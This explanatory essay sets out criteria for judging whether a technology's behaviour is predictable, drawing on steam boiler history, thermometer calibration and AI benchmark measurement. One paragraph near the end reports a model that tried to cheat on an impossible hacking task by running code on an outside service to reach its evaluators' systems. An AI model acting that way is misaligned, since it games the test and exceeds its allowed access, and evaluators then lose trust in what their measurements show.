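# Criteria for judging when a novel technology's behaviour has become predictable

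## What it means for a technology's behaviour to be predictable

A technology's behaviour is predictable to the extent that someone can correctly state in advance what it will do under given conditions, including how it will fail. New technologies are often not predictable. People adopt them because they work most of the time, and learn only later how often and in which circumstances they fail. Steam boilers went through this stage in the nineteenth century. Regulators, insurers and anyone deciding how closely to supervise a machine now need to know how predictable driverless cars and AI agents are. AI agents are AI models that use software tools to carry out tasks in several steps.

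*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) defines AI predictability as the extent to which people can anticipate a system's "validity indicators", meaning measurable outcomes that matter to someone, such as whether an answer is correct or a car arrives safely. A system can be predictable in this sense even if nobody can foresee everything it does. For example, a company that asks a language model for a marketing speech wants wording it could not have come up with itself, but it would like to know beforehand whether the speech will follow the outline and avoid giving offence.

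### Predictability and reliability

Reliability is how often a system does what it should. Engineers usually work with the failure rate instead, which is the number of failures divided by the exposure, the amount of use in which they occurred. Exposure may be measured in hours, miles, tasks or demands (occasions on which a standby device has to act). For example, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) quotes a target for US civil aviation of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

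A system can be unreliable and still predictable. A glossary of AI terms in *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues* (2022) distinguishes the two properties because "failing could be predictable". *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* illustrates this with six imaginary self-driving systems that all have an average performance of 62.5 per cent. System A does worse as the road gets more winding, and system B does worse as the fog thickens. C and D respond to both factors together. No simple formula based on bends and fog captures the failures of E and F. The owner of A can use a map to decide which trips to entrust to the car, but the owner of E learns almost nothing from the map or the weather report.

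A technology that fails predictably can be more useful than one that fails much less often but at random. Suppose a firm has 10,000 invoices to process and can choose between two programs. The first fails on 10 per cent of them, always the handwritten ones. Staff can process those 1,000 invoices themselves and leave the other 9,000 to the program, which will handle them without error. The second fails on only 1 per cent, but the 100 failures are scattered at random, so staff would have to check all 10,000 invoices to catch them. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) argue in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* that a less capable AI system whose failures follow identifiable features of the task is "substantially more deployable" than a more accurate one that fails unpredictably. They argue that unpredictable failure leaves an organisation either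 to have people review everything, which removes much of the efficiency gain, or to accept a risk it cannot assess.

Whether the first program is the better choice depends on whether the operator can recognise the troublesome invoices in advance and has someone free to process them by hand. If not, the first program leaves 1,000 errors and the second leaves 100. The second may also be the better choice where errors are cheap to correct. A system that always fails is perfectly predictable, which is why *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* recommends balancing predictability and performance.

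Writers use "reliability" and "predictability" in different ways. Rabanser and colleagues treat predictability as one of four dimensions of reliability, and use it more narrowly to mean whether an agent's own confidence matches its results.

### Rates, single outcomes and kinds of failure

If a program fails at random on 1 per cent of invoices, a manager can predict roughly how many invoices in a large batch will fail, but not which ones. If the failures are independent and the rate holds steady, about 95 in every 100 batches of 10,000 invoices will contain between 80 and 120 failures, so the manager can plan for that number.

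Radioactive decay is a pure case of behaviour that is predictable in aggregate but not individually. Of a million atoms of iodine-131, about half decay within eight days, and chance rarely shifts the count by more than a thousand or so, but no measurement reveals when a particular atom will decay. Dice are similar for practical purposes, and *Perceived System Predictability* (Schuff, Adel and Vu, 2026) uses them to distinguish two sources of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not having observed enough, and more observation reduces it. Aleatory uncertainty comes from randomness in the thing itself, so a person may know exactly how a die works and still be unable to predict the next roll.

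*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* turns this into a formula. Let *v* be the outcome of a use (1 for success, 0 for failure), let *p̂* be a forecast of the probability of success, and let *S* be a rule that scores the forecast against the outcome, with lower scores better. The unpredictability of a system is then the lowest average score that any available forecasting method can reach:

$$\mathbb{Q} = \min_{\hat{p}\,\in\,\mathcal{F}_b} \mathbb{E}\,[\,S(\hat{p}, v)\,]$$

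Here $\mathcal{F}_b$ stands for the forecasting methods that someone can use with an amount *b* of data, computing power and other resources. A common choice for *S* is the Brier score, the squared difference between forecast and outcome. For a biased coin that lands heads 70 per cent of the time, the best possible forecast is 0.7 on every toss. Its average score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, and further study of the coin cannot bring that to zero.

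The formula implies that predictability is relative to the forecaster. "At random" often means that nobody has found the pattern yet, and a system may become more predictable without changing, because somebody has kept better records or thought of a better variable. The formula also implies that a good average score doesn't show that a forecaster can predict individual failures. A forecaster who gives a 99 per cent chance of success before every invoice earns a Brier score of 0.0099, very close to perfect, but never flags a failure. Predicting single outcomes therefore requires a separate check of whether the forecasts are lower for the cases that go wrong. *PredictaBoard* (2025), a benchmark for this kind of prediction, uses the term "assessor" for a forecaster that takes the features of one input and returns the probability that a language model will answer it correctly.

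A third thing to predict is the kind of failure, meaning a group of failures with the same cause or mechanism. Engineers need to know what kinds to expect so they can build in protection. Rabanser and colleagues note that the US nuclear regulator models thousands of potential failure modes in reactors. The kind of failure can change even when the rate is steady. For example, the invoice program might make 100 errors in January by misreading digits and 100 in June by paying the wrong supplier, and the damage would differ.

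### Explanation and the feeling of predictability

Explaining a system's behaviour is different from predicting it. When a delivery robot fails to bring a parcel, the field of explainable AI tries to find out why. For predictability, according to *Predictable Artificial Intelligence*, the important question is whether anybody could have anticipated the failure. Holland Michel (2020), in *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a study of military AI for the UN's disarmament research institute, also separates the demand that AI do what people expect from the demand that it do so for intelligible reasons.

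Explanation and prediction can exist without each other. The die is fully understood, but nobody can predict its next roll. The passenger in system A can forecast a trip from the bends in the road while knowing nothing about the software. Explanations are most useful to a forecaster when conditions change, because a known mechanism gives some grounds for predicting behaviour outside the tested range.

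Users' feeling of being able to predict a system is measured separately from how accurately they predict it. Schuff and colleagues measure this feeling by averaging users' ratings of six statements, such as "I can tell which responses the system will likely give", on a seven-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement. In one experiment, they showed 200 people 20 verdicts by a simple program that labels sentences as positive or negative in mood, then asked them to guess its verdicts on new sentences. When the researchers added random noise to the program, people guessed less accurately but felt no less able to predict it. Explanations changed how able people felt to predict the program, but not how accurately they guessed.

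The two noisy versions had only 25 participants each, so the study could have missed a small drop in the feeling. The program was also much simpler than a language model. The feeling was somewhat related to how well people guessed. Still, a user's confidence is poor evidence about a system when the user may not have noticed its randomness.

### A claim in five parts

As it stands, the claim "This chatbot is predictable" can't be tested, because no observation would count against it. A usable claim has five parts: the system class, the operating conditions, the behaviour in question, the accuracy of the forecast and the period it covers. The system class is the set of systems that one judgement covers, such as one combination of aircraft and engine, or one AI model with its tools and settings. The operating conditions are the inputs, users, surroundings and permitted uses for which the claim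 holds. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* has a similar scheme, which includes problem instances, systems, users, a measure of validity and a time horizon.

| Part of the claim | Example |
|---|---|
| System class | One version of one language model, with its present instructions, refund tool and settings |
| Operating conditions | Refund requests in written English from the airline's own customers, for tickets less than a year old |
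| Behaviour | The chatbot grants a refund that the airline's rules forbid |
| Accuracy | In each month this happens in 0.8 to 1.2 per cent of requests |
| Period | January to June 2027, or until someone changes the model, the instructions, the tool or the rules |

A monthly error rate of either 3 per cent or 0.1 per cent of requests would refute this claim. At 0.1 per cent, the airline's chatbot would be more reliable than forecast, but the forecast would still be wrong.

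The accuracy required of a prediction should depend on the number of requests. With 20,000 requests a month and a true error rate of 1 per cent, the airline should expect 200 errors, and the count will almost never fall outside the permitted range of 160 to 240 by chance alone. With 500 requests a month, it should expect five errors. The permitted range is then four to six, and the count will fall outside it by chance in about half of all months, even if the true rate stays the same. The problem is harder when failure rates are very low, and engineers handle it with upper bounds, the highest failure rates still compatible with the record.

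The example concerns a rate, but the airline could make claims of the same form about single outcomes (a filter that flags one request in ten will catch nine in ten of the errors) or about kinds of failure (every error will belong to one of four listed kinds). It may be able to support one of these claims and not the others.

None of them covers requests in German or customers who try to trick the chatbot. This narrowness is less of a drawback than it seems. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* calls the conditions under which a system is forecast to work its "validity envelope", and points out that even a fragile system can be useful to people who know where its envelope ends.

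### Technology readiness levels

Engineers rate the maturity of new technology using technology readiness levels, a NASA scale that defence departments and the European Union have also adopted. The levels run from 1, for basic technology research, to 9, for systems test, launch and operations (*NPR 7123.1D*, NASA's requirements for systems engineering). Reaching level 9 does not necessarily make a technology predictable, because the scale records where the technology has worked. *Technology Assessment/Insertion*, an appendix to NASA's engineering handbook, says that a readiness level is, at its most basic, "a description of the performance history" of a system, and that assigning one means finding out what was demonstrated and under what conditions.

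Under the definition in the National Academies' *A Constrained Space Exploration Technology Program* (2008), a system reaches technology readiness level 9 when the final product has operated successfully in an actual mission, as shown by "documented mission operational results". The definition sets no minimum number of missions and no maximum failure rate, so a system that fails on half its missions has an even chance of reaching level 9 on its first. According to the US Government Accountability Office's *TRA Guide*, a readiness assessment does not measure a project's risk level or its ability to meet performance goals.

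A readiness level strictly specifies two parts of the five-part claim, the system and the conditions. If engineers put a proven system into a new architecture and a new environment, NASA drops it from level 9 to level 5 until further analysis or tests justify a higher level. A readiness level does not include a forecast with a stated accuracy and period, though some industrial scales come closer to doing so. The top level in *TRL Definition*, the scale used by the Malaysian oil company Petronas, requires more than three years of operation "with acceptable reliability". This adds a minimum operating time, but the definition does not quantify "acceptable".

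### The criteria

The evidence for a five-part claim has to meet five criteria. Measurement comes first because weak measurement would undermine the other four.

1. The measurements are trustworthy, so that tests and incident records capture the behaviour that the claim is about.
2. The failure rate rests on enough exposure, which operators accumulate by widening the permitted use in steps and testing again after changes.
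3. Forecasts that someone recorded before the event come true about as often as the forecaster said they would.
4. New kinds of failure turn up more and more rarely as use continues.
5. Standards contain measurable results or numerical design rules, and insurers are willing to put a price on the risk.

How well a class of systems meets these criteria can depend on the use. Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent that succeeds on 90 per cent of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable as an autonomous system. A programmer who reads every suggestion before accepting it needs only a rough idea of the error rate. An airline that lets the same agent pay refunds without supervision also needs to know which requests the agent will get wrong, or at least what its worst mistakes will be.

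## How steam boilers went from unexplained explosions to a written code

Steam boilers took more than a century to become predictable. James Watt ran his engines at 5 to 15 pounds per square inch (psi) and opposed higher pressures because he expected them to cause explosions. After his patent expired in 1800, Oliver Evans in the United States and Richard Trevithick in England built high-pressure engines, which soon drove steamboats. The computer scientist Nancy Leveson recounts this history in *High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software* (1992) and cites an official estimate that 233 steamboat explosions killed 2,562 people in the United States between 1816 and 1848. The economists Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (1994), cite a historian's estimate of 3,270 deaths for the same years.

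### Early theories of explosions

Engineers soon learned much about how steam behaved in the cylinder. But as Leveson notes, they knew little about how pressure built up in the boiler, how corrosion weakened it or why it burst. They fitted safety valves to release steam when the pressure became dangerous, and lead plugs to melt if the boiler overheated, but the number of explosions continued to increase.

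Some people thought that water inside the boiler broke down into hydrogen and oxygen, and that the hydrogen exploded at some high temperature. Others thought that water pumped into an overheated boiler flashed into steam at enormous pressure. Steamboat men on the western rivers believed that only a sudden rise in pressure could burst a boiler.

These theories led to different predictions and so different advice. An engineer who believed in flashing would hesitate to pump water into an overheated boiler, while one who feared only sudden rises in pressure would see little danger in a slow rise. In Britain, according to an account of the engineer William Fairbairn on Electric Scotland, the competing theories often puzzled juries at inquests, and coroners commonly called in an independent engineer to help.

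Boatmen knew that explosions tended to follow low water. Langlois and colleagues explain that most explosions happened at or near docks, where crews kept the fires burning during a stop to save time. The main drive shaft powered the pumps that fed the boiler, so the pumps stopped when the boat did. The water level then fell, and the fire overheated and weakened the exposed metal. Boatmen could therefore have said when a boiler was most at risk, even though they were wrong about why.

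### The Franklin Institute experiments

Manufacturers, craftsmen and inventors founded the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia in 1824 to promote the "mechanic arts". In 1827 it offered a silver medal for a way to make boilers less likely to explode, but nobody won it. In 1830 the *Helen McGregor* exploded at Memphis and killed about 60 people. The Treasury Secretary, Samuel Ingham, then agreed to spend about $1,500 on experiments proposed by Alexander Dallas Bache, a professor of natural philosophy. Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* calls these experiments the first private research the federal government paid for.

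Between 1831 and 1836, Bache's team tested the theories. They built a glass boiler 14 inches long with brass ends, and an iron one three feet long inside a brick furnace. Both had thermometers and a water gauge. To test the flashing theory, they injected water into a boiler full of hot steam. The pressure fell further the more water they added. To test the belief about sudden rises in pressure, they took a boiler to an abandoned quarry and gradually raised its pressure until it exploded. They also showed that water did not break down into hydrogen and oxygen inside a boiler.

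The team then examined the safety devices. French law required steamboats to carry plugs made of an alloy that would melt at a set temperature. The team found that steam pressure could force some of the metals out of the alloy, which made the plug less effective. Bache solved this by enclosing the alloy in a metal tube that let heat through but protected it from the pressure.

The team also criticised the gauge cocks, taps that an engineer opened to see whether water or steam came out. At high pressure, escaping water partly turns to steam at once, so the two are easy to confuse. Crews might therefore miss low water, their only warning sign. Meanwhile, the chemist Walter Johnson led a second group that measured the strength of iron and copper at high temperatures.

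The findings spread slowly. According to Langlois and colleagues, the institute published the report in its journal but printed only 500 separate copies, and few people on the rivers knew of it. In 1849 the Commissioner of Patents included long extracts in a report that had a print run of 10,000 copies. In about 1860, an item in Scientific American still blamed an explosion in Chicago on pumping water into an overheated boiler. In 1872 a trade magazine included in the online collection *Boiler Explosions* was still arguing against the idea that electricity caused explosions.

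### The acts of 1838 and 1852

In April 1838 the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati and killed 151 people by one count. Congress passed the first federal safety law later that year. It required inspectors to examine steamboat boilers twice a year, but set no criteria for passing or failing them. An inspector's only income was the $5 fee that boat owners paid for each visit. Langlois and colleagues describe many of the inspections as perfunctory or fraudulent, and say that even a thorough visual inspection was essentially useless without a pressure test.

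In 1852 Congress passed a stricter law for passenger boats. It required inspectors to test each boiler once a year by filling it with water and raising the pressure to one and a half times the working pressure. The working pressure could not exceed 110 psi, so a boiler at that limit had to withstand 165 psi. Pressurized water stores much less energy than steam, so a weak boiler would usually leak or split during the test rather than explode. Passing the test gave inspectors reason to predict that an individual boiler would hold its working pressure until the next inspection.

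The act also required an adequate water supply and a safety valve in a locked case, which stopped crews from tampering with it. Inspectors could license engineers and order changes at any time. Invention & Technology reports that a panel advising Philadelphia's city council had already recommended locked valves and boiler tests in 1817, well before anyone had disproved the false theories.

### Explosions per person-mile

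Raw counts of explosions and deaths do not show whether steamboats were becoming safer, because traffic was growing quickly. The historian Louis Hunter complained in 1949 that nobody could work out the risk of steamboat travel without figures for mileage and passengers. Later researchers estimated both, and Langlois and colleagues used the estimates to calculate explosions and deaths per million person-miles on the western rivers. A person-mile is one passenger or crew member travelling one mile. The table shows six of the 36 years they cover. Multiplying each year's rates by its person-miles gives the yearly counts.

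| Year | Person-miles (millions) | Explosions | Deaths | Explosions per million person-miles | Deaths per million person-miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1825 | 50 | 4 | 30 | 0.080 | 0.60 |
| 1838 | 594 | 14 | 282 | 0.024 | 0.47 |
| 1851 | 1,792 | 10 | 150 | 0.0056 | 0.084 |
| 1852 | 2,036 | 16 | 238 | 0.0079 | 0.12 |
| 1853 | 2,295 | 5 | 10 | 0.0022 | 0.0044 |
| 1860 | 2,777 | 6 | 111 | 0.0022 | 0.040 |

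Steamboat travel became much safer per mile between 1825 and 1851, before the 1852 act. Explosions per million person-miles fell by 93 per cent and deaths by 86 per cent. Annual explosions rose from 4 to 10 and annual deaths from 30 to 150 over the same period, while traffic grew about 36-fold.

The highest explosion rate in the series, 0.101 for 1830, is doubtful because the traffic figures for that year are identical to those for 1828, although traffic was growing. The true rate was probably lower.

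The size of the improvement also depends on the measure of exposure. Person-miles are the right measure for a passenger's risk, but hours of operation would be better for judging the boilers' safety, because carrying more people lowers the rate per person-mile without making the boilers any safer. The paper gives the fleet's tonnage but not its boiler hours. Explosions per ton fell about fivefold between 1825 and 1851, compared with fourteenfold per person-mile. Boats also came to run more days each year, so the improvement per boiler hour was probably more than fivefold.

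### Regulation or gradual improvement

In *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power* (1966), the historian John Burke argued that the unregulated system had failed and that federal regulation fixed it. Leveson, who draws on Burke, also credits the 1852 act with correcting the problem on steamboats. Langlois and colleagues agree that the act had a dramatic initial effect but deny that the system had been out of control before it.

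They tested this with a regression, a statistical model that separated the effects of time, the average age of the fleet, the number of people per boat and the 1852 act. Their results imply that, with the other factors held constant, explosions per million person-miles fell by about 16 per cent a year. The 1852 act was associated with a further drop of about 65 per cent in explosions and 83 per cent in deaths. They found no significant effect of the 1838 act.

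To check the timing, they reran the model as if the act had come in other years. Dates of 1848 and 1850 gave no significant effect, and 1854 and 1856 gave a weaker one than the actual date, 1852. The raw counts also suggest a change around 1852. Explosions fell from 96 in the years 1844 to 1851 to 47 in the years 1853 to 1860, although traffic nearly doubled.

Without the act, safety would probably still have improved, but later. When Langlois and colleagues projected the earlier trend forward, the projected explosion rate was more than four times the actual rate in 1853, but only 1.7 times the actual rate by 1860.

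The cause of the decline before 1852 is less clear. Langlois and colleagues point to many small improvements in workshops and on boats. Shortly before the act, many boats acquired a "doctor pump", which kept supplying the boiler with water while the boat was docked. Glass water gauges became practical around 1850, when makers developed a glass that steam did not cloud. Ownership also became more concentrated, which may have given owners more reason to train and supervise their crews.

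The economists suggest that federal research may have done more for safety than regulation did, but their model cannot show this because its time trend combines the effects of research with those of better pumps, iron and training. The dates also count against research as the main cause of the early decline, since the explosion rate had already fallen by 86 per cent by 1848 and the institute's findings were not printed in large numbers until 1849. Gradual practical improvement is a more likely explanation. Research may have mattered more through its influence on the law, since the institute had recommended inspections and minimum standards for safety devices in the 1830s.

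The number of explosions was easier to predict than the number of deaths. The regression accounted for 88 per cent of the variation in the explosion rate but only 43 per cent of the variation in the death rate. Five explosions killed 10 people in 1853, and six killed 111 in 1860. In April 1865 the *Sultana* exploded near Memphis with more than 2,200 people on board. More than 1,500 died, according to *The True Harnessing of Steam*, a history by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers.

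### Insurance, the code and the single stamp

The steamboat acts did not cover locomotives or boilers on land, which continued to explode. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, inspected boilers before it insured them. In 1889 its inspectors reported 105,187 defects, called 8,420 of them dangerous and condemned 478 boilers, according to its monthly journal, *The Locomotive*. They sorted the defects by type, such as corrosion, fractured plates and overloaded safety valves.

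The company's records of explosions were less reliable. It counted 180 in 1889, but relied largely on newspaper reports. When several boilers exploded together, it counted each one separately. Differences in counting might explain why sources disagree about 1880. ASME gives 159 explosions for that year and Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere* gives 170, from Hartford's records, but neither explains its method.

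About 100,000 boilers were in service in the United States by 1890, so 180 explosions a year would mean that roughly one in 560 exploded annually. ASME says boilers had not become much safer as their numbers grew, but it gives no earlier number of boilers for comparison, so its judgement has the same weakness as the raw steamboat counts.

Engineers still could not reliably calculate the strength of some common parts. In February 1890, *The Locomotive* compared two rules for predicting when a flat, unbraced boiler end would burst, using four experiments. The first rule, from the engineer William Rankine, predicted 43 psi for an end that burst at 280 psi. Across the four experiments, the actual bursting pressure was 6.5 to 10.3 times Rankine's figure. The second rule, from a boiler-shop foreman named Samuel Nicholls, was within 16 per cent each time, but Nicholls had derived it from the same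 experiments, so they were not an independent test. The journal warned readers not to rely on his rule for ends of very different proportions. It advised them to avoid flat ends where possible and use domed ones, whose strength engineers understood better.

Inspection could also miss serious defects. American Machinist reported that a Hartford inspector died because of a crack that one witness thought no inspection could have found without cutting the boiler to pieces.

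According to Brennan's *One Code, One Inspector, One Stamp, One Hundred Years*, Hartford drew up specifications for boilers in 1888, and the boiler manufacturers' association adopted them the next year. Most of the country still had no common rules. In 1905, boiler explosions killed 383 people in the United States and 14 in Britain, which by then enforced high standards. The difference is large, though Leveson, who gives these figures, does not say how many boilers each country had. In March 1905, an explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people. Massachusetts then adopted rules with numerical limits, including a maximum of 25 psi for cast-iron boilers.

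ASME set up a committee in 1911 to write a code that any state could use. Its members included boiler manufacturers, professors, a steel producer and an insurance engineer. Some manufacturers objected to limits on pressure, and one accused ASME of trying to sabotage his company. The first edition, *Rules for the Construction of Stationary Boilers and for Allowable Working Pressures*, appeared in 1915 and, according to ASME, had 114 small pages.

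States still required their own stamps, and a campaigner for uniform laws said he had seen a boiler with 22. In 1919, state officials formed the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors to enforce the ASME code, aiming for "one code, one inspector, and one stamp". By 1924, Brennan reports, 20,000 boilers carried the board's designation. A common code and stamp made it easier to treat boilers from different states as one system class and to combine their safety records.

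### Leveson's comparison with software

Leveson argued in 1992 that software was repeating this history. Boilers had lagged behind the engines they supplied, and she thought methods of writing software had similarly lagged behind computer hardware. In her view, engineers were again relying on safety measures without understanding the failures those measures were meant to prevent.

One of Leveson's examples is N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program and the computer uses the majority answer. Engineers adapted the idea from hardware, where duplicate parts protect against random breakdowns. If three programs each fail independently on one input in 1,000, two or more will fail together on about three inputs in a million. But if they all fail on the same difficult inputs, the majority will be wrong as often as a single program. Leveson cites experiments that cast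 doubt on whether the failures are independent.

She also described the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine. Its designers left out the usual hardware safety interlocks and relied on software checks, and the machine gave patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. She advised engineers to keep designs simple, retain independent hardware protection and test by experiment whether programming methods work. She warned against standards that require a particular method before anyone has shown that it improves safety.

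The comparison has weaknesses. Leveson's history, written two years before the paper by Langlois and colleagues, emphasises the rising number of accidents and leaves out the falling rate. She herself notes that computers can control systems in which even a few accidents would be disastrous. Society could not wait for hundreds of failures in such systems, as it did with steamboats.

Software's failure record is also harder to use than that of boilers. A boiler that holds 165 psi in a test will almost certainly hold 110 psi that day, but a program that handles one input correctly may fail on a slightly different one. Corrosion weakens each boiler separately, whereas a programming error is present in every copy. The western steamboat engine had reached its basic form by the end of the 1830s, so later experience came mostly from similar machines. A software company can change its product overnight,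 and the old failure rate may then no longer apply.

### The order in which boilers met the criteria

Measurement improved before standards, insurance or a national code existed. By 1836 the Franklin Institute had measured how heat and pressure affected boilers, although crews had no practical glass water gauge until about 1850. In 1852 passenger steamboats became subject to numerical standards and annual pressure tests, and the tests helped predict how individual boilers would behave. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company began offering insurance in 1866, long before the national code of 1915.

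Congress passed both steamboat acts without knowing the number of explosions per person-mile, which historians could estimate only in the twentieth century. The case shows that useful standards can come before a good estimate of the failure rate. But without that estimate, people at the time could not tell that steamboats were already becoming safer or measure how much the 1852 act had helped.

Records from the 1990s suggest that the main kinds of boiler failure had become stable. The National Board's *The Trend of Boiler/Pressure Vessel Incidents* (1997) lists low water, operator error and poor maintenance as the leading causes throughout 1992 to 1996. North America still had 2,087 incidents in 1996, many much less serious than an explosion, but most failures had familiar causes. Steamboat crews already knew in the 1830s that low water was dangerous.

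## Checking that the measurements can be trusted

A failure rate is only as good as the method used to count the failures. Steamboat crews misread their gauge cocks, and the Hartford company took its list of boiler explosions largely from newspapers. Before a failure rate can support a claim about predictability, the measurement behind it has to pass four tests:

- The same people get the same result when they repeat it (repeatability).
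- Another laboratory gets the same result (reproducibility).
- The standard or answer key is correct.
- The results agree with what happens in use.

These checks are easier when a better instrument is available. A shopkeeper can test a scale with a certified weight, but no comparable standard exists for the honesty of a language model or the dependability of an AI agent. Early thermometer makers had the same difficulty.

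### Making thermometers without a trusted thermometer

In 1693 the astronomer Edmond Halley complained that each workman graduated thermometers by his own standards, "without any agreement or reference to one another". A reading of 60 degrees on one maker's thermometer therefore could not be compared with a reading on another's. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on the philosopher Hasok Chang's 2004 history of thermometers of the same title, quotes Halley's complaint.

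Thermometer makers needed fixed points, which are events that always happen at the same temperature. Boiling water was a candidate, but nobody had a thermometer good enough to confirm this. Makers could start with a thermoscope, a tube of liquid or air that shows whether one thing is hotter than another but gives no number. If the liquid rises to the same mark each time water boils, the boiling point is probably steady. Experimenters found that the temperature of boiling water varied, because water can get hotter than its normal boiling point before bubbles form. In 1777 a Royal Society committee recommended hanging the thermometer in the steam rather than in the water.

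Two fixed points did not settle the readings in between. The lecture notes from NYU reproduce a comparison of three thermometers, each marked 0 where water freezes and 100 where it boils, with equal divisions between:

| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

At most one of the thermometers could be right at the midpoint. To find out whether mercury expands evenly with temperature, an experimenter would have to measure the temperature some other way, and the same doubt applied to every other thermometer. Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement, because the measurement depends on a law ("nomos" in Greek) that nobody can test without already having that measurement.

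In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault tested thermometers without assuming any such law, by comparing ones of the same type that differed in construction. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures, so they could not all be right. Air thermometers agreed closely even when he filled them with air at different densities. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* describes this kind of agreement, or comparability, as a minimal condition for measuring anything, since one situation cannot have several temperatures at once.

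Regnault had not proved that air thermometers were correct, because they might all have shared an error. His comparisons also went no higher than about 340°C, according to NYU's notes. But his results were good enough for other scientists to use, and their work later helped improve the instruments. Chang calls this process epistemic iteration.

Measurements of higher temperatures were much worse. In 1782 the potter Josiah Wedgwood began measuring the heat of kilns by how much pieces of clay shrank. His conversion to Fahrenheit put the melting point of cast iron at nearly 18,000 degrees, when it is about 2,200. His critics used other methods, such as timing how long a hot object took to cool. Chang argues that each rival method was as poorly established as Wedgwood's, and that their main strength was that they agreed with one another. Such agreement is fairly good evidence if the methods have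 different weaknesses, but poor evidence if they share one, as two AI graders might if their developers trained them on similar text.

### Repeatability and reproducibility

A kitchen scale that gives 499, 500 and 501 grams for the same bag of flour is repeatable to about a gram. It could still be about 50 grams out every time, and its owner might not notice until a neighbour weighed the bag on a different scale.

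Physicists had a more persistent version of this problem when they measured how long neutrons last outside an atom before decaying. Teams that stored neutrons in a container and counted those left found an average lifetime of about 878 seconds. In 2013, a team that counted decays in a beam of neutrons reported about 888 seconds. Both methods had stated margins of error of only a second or two, so at least one contained an error that repeating the experiment in the same laboratory had not exposed.

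Repeated tests of an AI system can give different results because the system itself varies. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times and turned off the deliberate randomness in word choice where the models allowed it. Agents still often passed a task on one run and failed it on the next. One cause is rounding in the computer's arithmetic, which can change with the number of other requests the server is handling.

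An average over many results varies less than a single result, as with the batches of invoices. Suppose an agent has a 70 per cent chance of passing each of 50 tasks. If it attempts each task once, its score will usually fall within about 13 percentage points of 70, so a ten-point gap between two agents could easily be due to chance. If it attempts each task 20 times, its score will usually fall within three points of 70. The extra runs don't measure how it would do on other tasks.

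Reproducing an AI result is harder than repeating it, because a second laboratory usually connects the model to its tools with different software. Rabanser and colleagues used one software set-up for each benchmark and warn that another could give qualitatively different results. When two laboratories disagree, they may have made a measurement error or tested different system classes. They can find out which by running each other's set-ups.

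Independent laboratories may also lack the data. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a test in which the company takes past ChatGPT conversations, deletes the old model's last reply and has a new model write one. OpenAI uses the new replies to estimate how often the new model will misbehave after release. Outsiders cannot see those conversations, so OpenAI also tried the method on 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection. On average, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. An outside auditor could therefore use public data to catch a tenfold error in a company's figures, but probably not an error of 50 per cent.

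### A correct answer key

When NASA launched the Hubble Space Telescope in 1990, its pictures were blurred because the main mirror had the wrong shape. The manufacturer had polished the mirror very precisely to match an optical testing device in which one lens sat 1.3 millimetres out of place. Less precise instruments had shown that something was wrong, but the company trusted the more precise device.

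An AI benchmark can have the same fault. In τ-bench, an AI agent at a customer-service desk talks to a simulated customer and changes bookings or pays refunds in a database. A program compares the outcome with an answer key. In 2025 Cuadron and colleagues found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, including wrong answers in the key and ambiguous instructions. Rabanser and colleagues compared results on all 50 tasks with those on the 26 sound ones. Accuracy was significantly higher on the sound tasks for all the agents. Calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, improved more than any other reliability measure.

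Errors in the answer key make a well-calibrated agent look overconfident. Suppose an agent solves 80 per cent of tasks and always gives its confidence as 80 per cent. If the key marked it wrong on all 24 faulty tasks, it would pass about 21 of the 50, or 42 per cent, and seem overconfident by 38 percentage points. In practice, some faulty tasks would still have produced the right mark, so the distortion would have been smaller.

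Removing the faulty tasks did not reliably improve consistency between runs. This is unsurprising, since a wrong answer key can mark the same correct answer wrong every time. An agent's results can look consistent even when the test grades them incorrectly.

Reducing the number of tasks from 50 to 26 also widens the margin of error for the 70 per cent agent from about 13 points to about 18. The remaining tasks may be easier than the ones removed, which could explain part of the rise in accuracy.

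A faulty test can even change the behaviour it records. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) once gave a model a hacking task that a configuration mistake had made impossible. The model tried so persistently to cheat that it ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach the institute's testing systems. It did no damage. Marking the run as a plain failure would have shown nothing about the model's hacking skill and would have hidden the more important result, which was its attempt to cheat.

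### Construct validity

Construct validity is the extent to which a test measures what it is meant to measure. The first air thermometers, in the seventeenth century, had poor construct validity. Air in a glass bulb expanded when it warmed and pushed down a column of liquid, but the tube was open at the bottom, so atmospheric pressure also moved the liquid. An approaching storm could therefore change the reading even if the temperature stayed the same. Two such instruments side by side would have agreed, even though both were partly measuring air pressure. Makers solved this by sealing the tube.

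Many AI benchmarks have names, such as "reasoning" or "safety", that are much broader than their tasks. Bean and colleagues, in *Measuring What Matters* (2025), had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks for such problems. Only 16 per cent of the studies used statistical methods to compare models, so many could not show whether a difference in scores was due to chance.

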